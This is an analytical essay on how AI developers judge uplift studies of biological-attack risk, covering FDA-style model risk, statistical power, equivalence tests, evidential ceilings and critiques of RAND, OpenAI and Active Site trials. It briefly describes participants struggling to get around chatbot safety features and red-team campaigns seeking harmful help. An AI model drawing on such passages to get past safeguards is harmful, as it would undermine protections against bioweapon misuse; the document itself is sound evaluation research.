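The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already varies its standard of evidence with the decision. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce data about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The agency asks how far it can trust such a model for a "context of use", meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. In AI release decisions, the uplift study corresponds to the AI model in FDA's guidance, because both produce the evidence.

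A company first states the question and the context of use, then assesses "model risk", the chance that the model's output leads to a wrong and harmful decision. Model risk depends on two things:

- **Influence** is how much weight the model's output has compared with other evidence.
- **Consequence** is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that harm is.

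The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking it. Both influence and consequence are high, so model risk is high. In the second, an AI system checks images of vials to see whether each contains the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is also high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and model risk is medium.

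As model risk rises, the performance criteria become stricter and FDA may ask for more detail. If the evidence for the model falls short, the company can test the model more rigorously, add controls or change the modelling approach. It can also bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, or give up the proposed use. A developer with a weak uplift study could similarly run a larger trial, add other tests, or begin with a small group of vetted users. Gekker and colleagues likewise ask, before designing an evaluation, whether it will be the only basis for the decision and whether experts will review the results.

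The FDA takes a similar approach to alternatives to animal testing, such as computer models and chips that hold human cells. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the agency warns that using a method in one regulatory review does not mean the method is generally approved. Similarly, an uplift study design that was good enough for one release decision may not be for the next.

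FDA issued its AI guidance as a draft in January 2025, and the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as one. Staff changes have added to the uncertainty about the guidance. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left.

The underlying concepts appear in final guidance on computer modelling from an international council of drug regulators and industry groups. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026. It covers AI among other methods, and companies following it rate influence, consequence and model risk as low, medium or high and justify each rating. FDA published the American version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026),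 as final but not legally binding guidance in June.

### Where the analogy with AI release fails

The comparison with drugs helps to show how much a decision depends on a piece of evidence. It is less helpful in other respects.

A drug company must convince a regulator that can refuse approval, but under voluntary safety policies, an AI developer often chooses the threshold, runs the study and judges the result itself. The FDA can also challenge a company's claim that a wrong decision would have mild consequences, while an AI developer may face no such challenge before release.

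Drug regulators can often compare a model's output with what actually happens. For example, a manufacturer can open a vial and measure its contents. Studies of biological attacks have no such check, so inferring real harm from a proxy task remains partly a matter of judgement. Malicious users also adapt to safeguards, which has little parallel in drug regulation.

General-purpose AI has no narrow list of uses to test. FDA faces the same problem with medical devices built on generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an August discussion paper in which the agency acknowledges that the limits of these devices' intended use may be uncertain and that exhaustive testing may be impractical. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That approach suits hosted AI models better than those with published weights, and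 it is risky for both when the concern is biological weapons.

### Fixing the standard before the results

A standard that varies with the decision creates a risk of motivated reasoning. After seeing a worrying result, a developer might decide that delay is very expensive or that the harm would be mild. Either change would raise the limit and could allow the model to pass.

Although the standard can vary between decisions, a developer can fix it for each one by recording the two costs and the resulting limit before anyone sees the data. Drug regulators encourage something similar. The FDA urges companies to discuss their plan for assessing an AI model before carrying it out, and to report any departures from it. The EMA asks for technical criteria in advance, with an explanation of how they match the model risk.

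Holding every decision to the same standard still involves a value judgement. A developer that always restricts models at a 50% probability of dangerous uplift treats false alarms and false clearances as equally bad, whether or not it says so. Rudner argued that scientists become more objective by being precise about such judgements, and that making them unconsciously leaves part of the scientific method uncontrolled.

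A limit fixed in advance can still be wrong. The developer loses revenue when it withholds a model, while most of the harm from a false clearance falls on other people. If a false clearance is actually 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, the limit rises from 1% to about 9%. People who do not profit from the release therefore need to check how the developer weighs the two errors.

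Motivated reasoning can also affect the probability estimate. A developer that has committed to a limit of 1% may still persuade itself that an ambiguous result means a probability of 0.9%. It can guard against this by writing down, before the trial, what it would conclude from a large effect, a small effect and no effect. If the consequences of a wrong decision really change after the results are in, it can publish the verdicts under both the old and new limits and explain why the limit changed.

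## When a study finds no significant effect

"No significant effect" is the hardest to interpret of the results a developer should plan for before a trial. The AI system may have made little difference, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference it made. Either can produce a non-significant result, so a reader also has to check the number of participants and which effect sizes fit the data.

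### The Active Site trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public trial of how LLMs affect novices' laboratory work in biology, and it found no significant effect on its main outcome. The researchers, most of whom work at Active Site, ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

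The LLM group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those released during the trial. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so these cannot explain the null result. Participants worked alone on five tasks and could attempt each as often as they liked.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed them. The uplift ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A one-sided test, used to check only whether LLMs help, gave a p-value of 0.759. This means that if LLMs made no difference, about three trials in four would produce a result at least this favourable to LLMs.

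| Outcome | Uplift difference, percentage points | Uplift ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting (preliminary task) | 4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
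| RNA quantification (final task) | 3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The LLM group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, which means no effect.

The main analysis counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. A per-protocol analysis, which includes only participants who followed the study plan, covered the other 128. The ratio for the core tasks was almost the same, at 0.80 (0.24 to 2.64), so dropout does not explain the null result. Among these 128 participants, 79.7% of those with LLMs succeeded in cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

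LLMs may also have helped people to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has completed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allows for this put the probability that LLMs increased progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

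Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a post hoc analysis, meaning one they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability under the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, well above the observed 0.79, because it includes results from the tasks at which the LLM group did better. The interval for the main result also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.

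These analyses are easy to confuse. The improvement of about 1.4 times is for completing a typical task, while the evidence on individual steps comes from a separate model. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), however, describes the 1.4 figure as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement".

### Which sizes of uplift remain possible

The main result makes a fivefold uplift on the core tasks unlikely, but it is consistent with LLMs doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. The upper limits of the ratio and difference intervals do not match exactly because the ratio could be especially high if the true success rate without LLMs were below the observed 6.6%.

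A developer with a threshold of 10 percentage points could therefore say that the uplift for these novices, with these models and tasks, was probably below it, but a developer whose threshold is a doubling of the success rate could not. Someone estimating the size of the risk also needs to consider the upper limit, since an increase of 6.9 percentage points would mean 69 more successes among 1,000 people who try.

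Hong and colleagues concluded that LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion and that the average uplift per task was probably modest. Their data support this only if a 2.5-fold uplift would not count as substantial. They also acknowledged that low success rates made the main result less informative, and warned against using it as a worst-case estimate.

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without LLMs. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. This ratio is outside the laboratory trial's interval, so the two trials probably got different results because their tasks differed, as well as because the laboratory trial had few successes.

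### Statistical power

A study's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if the true effect has a given size. Power increases with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It also depends on how often people succeed without AI.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, which would have required about 75 people per group. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. The control group's actual rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the researchers calculated, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. These odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with LLMs. A trial like this one would therefore miss a near doubling of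 the success rate almost two times in three.

Power calculated after a trial is often uninformative because researchers use the observed effect in the formula, which only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this by taking only the control group's success rate from the data and choosing the effect sizes themselves.

Anyone planning a study can estimate the number of people needed in each group from the two success rates, *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it:

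*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives 80% power in a two-sided test, which looks for effects in both directions, at the 5% significance level. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 317

A slightly more exact formula gives 320 participants per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Detecting a tripling would take only about 100 per group.

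A study's statistical power determines how much a null result should change a developer's mind. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model provides dangerous uplift. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would not. If the developer tested each one in a study with a 5% false-positive rate, 855 of the 900 harmless models would produce a null result.

- **With 30% power**, the study would miss 70 of the 100 dangerous models. Of the 925 null results, 70 would come from dangerous models, or 7.6%.
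- **With 95% power**, the study would miss only 5 dangerous models. Of the 860 null results, 5 would come from dangerous models, or about 0.6%.

If the developer's limit is 1%, only the study with 95% power supports releasing the model. The weaker study barely changes the original estimate of 10%. Starting from 10%, a null result can bring the probability below 1% only if the study's power is above about 91%.

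### Equivalence tests and zero successes

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that AI has no effect. A small study rarely has enough data to do that, so a developer that treats "not significant" as "safe" benefits from keeping its studies small.

An equivalence test removes that advantage. Researchers first choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then test whether the data contradict the assumption that the true effect is at least that large. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, checks an upper and a lower limit separately. If both tests use a 5% level, the study passes when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. Small studies have wide intervals, so they usually fail. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests whenever an uplift study finds no significant effect.

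For a rule-out claim, only the upper limit matters, because making attackers less capable is not a reason to restrict a model. Judging by the published 95% interval, the 90% interval for Active Site's main result would extend up to a ratio of about 2.2. The trial would pass if the upper limit were 3 but fail if it were 2, so researchers have to choose the limit before they see the data.

If nobody in a group succeeds, there is a simpler calculation. When each person has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* people fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is roughly:

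*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If no one in a study succeeds, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at about three divided by the number of participants. If none of the 77 people with LLMs had completed the core tasks, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.9%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 people with no successes, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000.

The bound on the success rate with AI also limits the uplift difference, which cannot be larger than that rate. It does not limit the uplift ratio, because the success rate without AI could be close to zero.

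### How strict should the significance level be?

Two proposals from 2026 appear to conflict. In one, Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies of dangerous capabilities to treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. They recommend a 5% significance level and at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. They also want researchers to be sparing with corrections for multiple tests, which make the standard for significance stricter when a study tests many outcomes, since some could look significant by chance.

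*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% (p < 0.005) for novel claims about AI's impact, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. It also recommends grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of dividing it into significant and non-significant. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

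The choice can determine whether the cell culture result is significant. Among participants who followed the study plan, the p-value was 0.025, which is significant at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task involves a distinct skill. The common Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four tasks, the level would fall to 1.25%, and the result would no longer be significant. It is also not significant at the 0.5% level. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected p-values, so that a correction does not hide a possible danger.

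The next table compares the two significance levels for a study designed to detect a doubling from 6.6%. It again assumes a 10% chance, before the study, that the model provides dangerous uplift, and counts any significant result as a finding of uplift.

| Significance level | People per group | Power | Probability of dangerous uplift after a null result | Probability after a significant result |
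|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 320 | 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 320 | 50% | 5.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 530 | 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 0.5% | 810 | 95% | 0.6% | 95% |

With the same number of people, the stricter level makes a significant result more convincing and a null result less so. The 5% level suits a decision about restricting a model that might help with biological attacks. After a significant result at that level, the model has a 64% probability of being dangerous, far above a 1% limit, so the developer would gain nothing from the stricter level and would miss more dangerous models.

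The 0.5% level suits claims that would do damage if wrong, such as a widely publicised finding that AI makes workers much more productive. It also suits restrictions on models whose possible harm is mild, for which the limit might be 80%. With 320 people per group, a result significant at the 5% level falls below that limit, while one significant at the 0.5% level exceeds it.

A strict significance level is dangerous if a developer treats a null result as clearance to release a model. Moving from 5% to 0.5% would then make release easier, even though it looks like a higher scientific standard.

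The size of the effect that researchers plan to detect can change the required sample size even more than the significance level does. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of concern. From a starting rate of 6.6%, detecting a fivefold uplift with 95% power takes fewer than 60 people per group, so Active Site's trial was large enough to detect one despite its low success rates. Detecting a doubling with the same power takes about 530 people per group.

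### The evidential ceiling

Some tests cannot provide strong evidence of safety even if they go perfectly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines an evaluation's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget. Evidence of danger and evidence of safety have separate ceilings.

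To update a belief about the risk, the evaluator multiplies the odds that it is high by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the risk is high divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

For a benchmark, the best evidence of safety is that the model never gives a harmful response. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of:

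(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The odds of the higher rate fall by less than a quarter. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result cuts the odds by a factor of about 14. A benchmark can therefore provide good evidence that a harm is not common, but almost no evidence about the rate of a harm that was already rare.

Larger benchmarks help only up to a point. For a clean result to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100, a benchmark needs 915 prompts if that rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur calculates that with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Evaluators of harms this rare should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark.

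The figures depend on which rates the evaluator compares. If the alternative to 1 in 1,000 were zero instead of 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio in the first example would be 0.59. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on the same request. Kaur recommends adjusting for this, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence.

A skilled red team's failure to get harmful help can be much stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than a null result on a benchmark. Suppose a red team gets harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, since the team fails against 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. If the team succeeded against 90% of both kinds, a failure would not change the odds. Developers can estimate the success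 rate against dangerous models by red-teaming a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that they often build such models but almost never publish the rate.

Kaur leaves uplift trials to later work and expects that they will need a different formula. A simple version is possible if researchers report only whether the result was significant. The likelihood ratio of a null result is then:

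(1 − power) ÷ (1 − significance level)

At a 5% significance level, a null result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.4 if the study has 30% power, but by a factor of 19 if it has 95% power. A developer can calculate this factor before recruiting participants.

Publishing the numbers can provide more evidence than reporting only that the result was not significant. Active Site's 4 successes with LLMs and 5 without are about 2.6 times as likely if LLMs make no difference as if they double the success rate. If the probability of a doubling was 10% before the study, the counts lower it to about 4%, while knowing only that the result was not significant would lower it to about 7%. Both probabilities are above a 1% limit. This calculation ignores the results for individual tasks, most of which favoured the LLM group.

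The ceiling is a limit on what the statistics can show. It does not establish that the prompts or tasks represent the real danger, which Kaur treats as a separate requirement.

### How RAND's 2024 study became "no effect"

In January 2024, two studies of LLMs and biological attacks reported null results within days of each other. Both had far fewer participants than Active Site's trial, and readers drew much stronger conclusions from them than the data supported.

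*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study by the research organisation RAND. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, fifteen teams of three planned biological attacks, and experts scored the plans. All the teams had internet access. In each of four scenarios, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot, but RAND did not name either.

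On a nine-point scale, teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was significant. Only four teams used each chatbot in the main comparison, so one unusually good or bad team could change a chatbot's average considerably.

The teams varied a great deal. Walsh recounts that the researchers added a team with extensive LLM experience partway through the study because others were struggling to get around the chatbots' safety features. The added team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had an LLM. That variation also makes any effect of the LLM harder to detect. Because teams struggled with the safety features, the result is weaker evidence about models without them.

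No team produced a plan that the experts thought likely to succeed. This sounds reassuring, but for the eight teams with chatbots in the main comparison, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. (The rule of three gives 37.5%, because it is less accurate for such small groups.)

The claims became stronger as people repeated them. The news site DailyAI reported that the researchers found "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans", and took this to mean that ChatGPT would only tell people what they could already find on Google. A forum post was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, although it also mentioned that the researchers wanted to make future tests more sensitive by including more LLMs and more people.

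Some of the overstatement may have come from RAND itself. Walsh quotes the report and its press release as concluding that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He objects that the study tested only planning. The conclusion would be too strong even if it were limited to planning, because the study was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

### OpenAI's study and the dispute over its statistics

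OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was a randomised study of 100 people. Half had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned people within each half to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts who were given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

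Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the accuracy of the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was significant.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it had chosen as a sign of greater concern. More people reached this level with GPT-4 on almost every question, but these differences were not significant either.

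OpenAI described the result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its summary, it says GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", which rules out anything larger. Later, it says GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and that the study could detect only very large effects. If the study could have missed a fairly large effect, the lack of a significant result does not show that the effect is mild. To support that claim, even the upper end of the confidence interval would have to be a mild effect.

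As with RAND's study, some readers ignored the uncertainty in OpenAI's result. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) quoted OpenAI's cautious interpretation but concluded that people probably did not need to worry too much for now. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although its text claimed only that models do not have a strong effect. Even Walsh, who criticised both studies, wrote that both had concluded that chatbots gave users no edge. But OpenAI had contrasted its result with RAND's, and suggested that its larger sample and unrestricted model might help to explain the difference.

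Critics also disputed whether OpenAI's result was null. The company had used a correction that made it harder for a result to count as significant, and Walsh reports that the results would have been significant without it. According to the forum post, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, similarly argued that OpenAI had used the wrong methods and underestimated the effect. The same scores could therefore support a headline that GPT-4 helps people plan biological attacks or one that it does not.

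The scoring may also have hidden some differences. Participants who missed an early step lost credit for later ones, even if they got those right. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who found nothing useful. This rule makes sense if an early mistake would ruin a real attempt, but it makes partial help from an LLM harder to see.

The experts' average gain would still be 0.88 points under a different statistical correction. A decision about releasing GPT-4 depended on how large the true gain might be and how much danger a gain of that size would add. OpenAI said it was uncertain whether the increases were meaningful and called for research into how large an effect would need to be to count as meaningful.

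## Whether the tasks, participants and date fit the question

A large trial can measure an effect precisely but for the wrong task, people or year. To find out how this happens in practice, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The researchers published their paper in March 2026 and revised it in May. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six concerned biology. Seven tested, at least in part, whether AI could help an attacker cause serious harm. Nine were already public, and three will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

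The researchers sorted the interviewees' problems into nine challenges and matched each to construct, internal or external validity. Four concern the fit between a study and the question it should answer: tasks that cover only some routes to harm, participants who stand in for people nobody can recruit, differences in skill with AI, and results that become outdated. The other five mostly concern the comparison between groups and how researchers report it.

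The sample was narrow. The researchers approached 53 people, and 16 agreed to take part. Fourteen were based in the United States, and ten had worked on only one uplift study. Only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies' own trials, which bear most directly on release decisions. Two of the paper's authors also worked on Active Site's laboratory trial. The interviews show which problems practitioners run into, but not how much each problem shifts a result. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) found related concerns in a survey of 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, who reported doubts about the validity of human studies and a shortage of time, money and participants.

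### Routes to harm that the tasks leave out

Attackers could take many routes, and researchers have to choose a few to study. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

The Active Site trial tested people who worked alone at a laboratory bench without a protocol or human help, and who had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the team made the conditions very challenging on purpose. A real attacker might have a skilled accomplice or pay someone else to do the work.

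*From Protocol to Pipette* describes a largely unexplored route in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or robots in a commercial laboratory carry it out. Part of this route already works. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that plan and use software tools on their own. Its developers had an OpenAI model write a protocol and run it on a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. The experiment did not compare novices with and without the model, so it does not measure uplift, but it shows that a lack of manual skill need not stop someone who can use a robot.

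Leaving routes out of a test usually makes uplift look too small, because an attacker can take whichever route works best. But it can also make uplift look too large. Suppose AI raises success on the tested route from 5% to 15%, while an untested route already succeeds 20% of the time without AI. An attacker who knows about the untested route gains nothing from AI's help with the tested one.

Testing a single stage of an attack can exaggerate the danger too. If AI raises success at one stage from 20% to 60%, but only 1% of people would get through the other stages, the overall success rate rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. The uplift ratio is 3 for both the stage and the whole attack, but AI adds 400 successes per 1,000 attempts at the stage and only 4 per 1,000 attempts at the whole attack.

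Untested routes are most dangerous when a developer relies on a study to rule out uplift before publishing a model's weights, because attackers will have years to find a route that the study didn't test. They matter less when a developer is deciding whether to switch on safeguards, because a large uplift on one plausible route is enough reason to do so. A risk estimate needs evidence about every important route and stage.

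### Different results at the computer and at the bench

Two trials published eight days apart in February 2026 may have reached different results because they used different tasks. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on laboratory tasks, while Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on computer tasks.

In the computer-based trial, the ten non-technical participants spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, while the 47 technical participants usually completed one long task each. Accuracy more than tripled overall, but the effect varied widely:

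| Task | Average score without LLMs | Average score with LLMs | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting questions) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Fragment (a coding task from ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology (an expert-level design problem) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight task sets where LLMs did not help. Its participants already had the key scientific paper, which probably left less for an LLM to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence for or against LLMs helping.

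The blog post *Novice Uplift?* argues that Long-Form Virology was the only task set with a plausible link to weapons, and that the others were too benign to reveal much about that risk. On this view, the trial found no uplift on the task set that mattered most. The criticism is overstated, because someone trying to make a virus would need to solve practical problems like those in the Virology Capabilities Test. But it is right that answering questions about pathogens is very different from producing one.

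The laboratory tasks differed in that participants had to complete many steps over several weeks, and one failed step could undo the earlier ones. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. Professional scientists report a similar pattern. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

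A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing a task or watching someone do it. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because videos show technique better than text does.

However, a lack of manual skill doesn't explain the pattern of results across tasks. The LLM group had its biggest advantage over the internet group in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling, but did slightly worse in molecular cloning, which begins with analysing DNA sequences on a computer. If manual skill had been the main obstacle, LLMs should have helped more with cloning than with cell culture.

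Bad advice explains this pattern better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which also took part in the computer-based trial, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with LLMs had requested the right DNA fragments for cloning but only 12 succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work itself. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their final attempt. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of these 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

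The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would have done had they chosen correctly, because people who did so were probably more capable to begin with. About 18% of people without LLMs succeeded at cloning, compared with 16% of those with LLMs. Bad advice can explain why having an LLM made so little difference, but not why cloning was so hard for people without one.

The two trials are therefore compatible. LLMs from 2025 greatly improved novices' answers to difficult questions, but the LLMs also made serious mistakes in a long practical project that was hard for other reasons too. A developer could reasonably cite the computer-based trial when deciding to filter biology questions. It should not use that trial's ratio to estimate how many more people could make a virus, or treat the laboratory result as evidence about a model that gives better advice.

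### Stand-ins for attackers

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they rely on students, professionals and paid staff, whose motives and circumstances differ. Gupta and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by giving participants a one-page biography of a fictional attacker. Each scenario also had a budget of $7,500, except the nuclear one, which had $75,000. Participants had six hours to write a plan, and those who later revised theirs with the model had four more hours. Because a real attacker might have months, the researchers told the graders not to mark plans down for being in note form.

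This allowance corrects for hurried writing but not for a lack of persistence. A fictional biography cannot give a volunteer a reason to keep going after weeks of failure. Most people who did the written tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also less reason to try hard.

Using stand-ins for attackers can make uplift look too small or too large. A determined attacker might get more out of an LLM by questioning it for longer. They might also learn to do the task without an LLM, which would leave less for it to add.

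An average across ordinary volunteers can also miss rare people who matter. Suppose one person in 100 has a combination of traits that would let them cause a catastrophe with AI's help. A group of 77 people would have a 46% chance of including no one like that. Even if it included one, a single extra success would barely change the group's average.

This is a serious problem for risk estimates, which depend on how real attackers would behave. It is less serious for a threshold that a developer defines by what novices can do, if the participants have the background the threshold specifies. A student who has taken one biology course can show whether a model makes difficult instructions usable, even if the student would never want to follow them.

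### Novices and experts

Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners and people with substantial expertise, though the nuclear scenario had no minimum requirement. They reasoned that beginners could not act on a model's instructions, while experts could plan an attack without the model. In their view, most safety policies focus on whether a model enables people to pose a credible threat when they otherwise could not.

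Gupta and colleagues' choice to exclude experts suits thresholds such as OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, which concern people with basic training, but not OpenAI's Critical or Anthropic's CB-2, which concern experts and well-resourced teams. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured uplift. But with random assignment, existing expertise would be similar in both groups and would largely cancel out. Experts might even show less uplift on an easy task, because they would do well without help.

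Experts and novices probably benefit in different ways. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the relevant discipline are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new abilities.

AI can cause more additional successful attacks among experts than among novices, even with a smaller uplift ratio. If 10,000 novices each attempt an attack, and AI raises their chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03%, the uplift ratio is 3 and there will be two more successes on average. If 100 experts each make an attempt, and AI raises their chance from 10% to 15%, the ratio is only 1.5, but there will be five more successes on average.

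The evidence on experts comes mainly from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although neither gain was significant. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial in which Claude 3 gave 30 experts no significant uplift.

Newer models appear to help experts more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a significant difference. However, the graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

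By November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a trial of experts in a physical laboratory, or a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. A developer that wants to rule out dangerous help to experts therefore has only written plans and automated tests as evidence. These can show that an expert's plan improved, but not that the expert could carry it out.

### Skill with AI

Uplift also depends on how well people use the model. The interviewee from an AI company predicted that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning about it.

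In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with LLMs sent an average of 23 prompts a day after their initial training, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. Between the second and eighth weeks, this group became less convinced that LLMs were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

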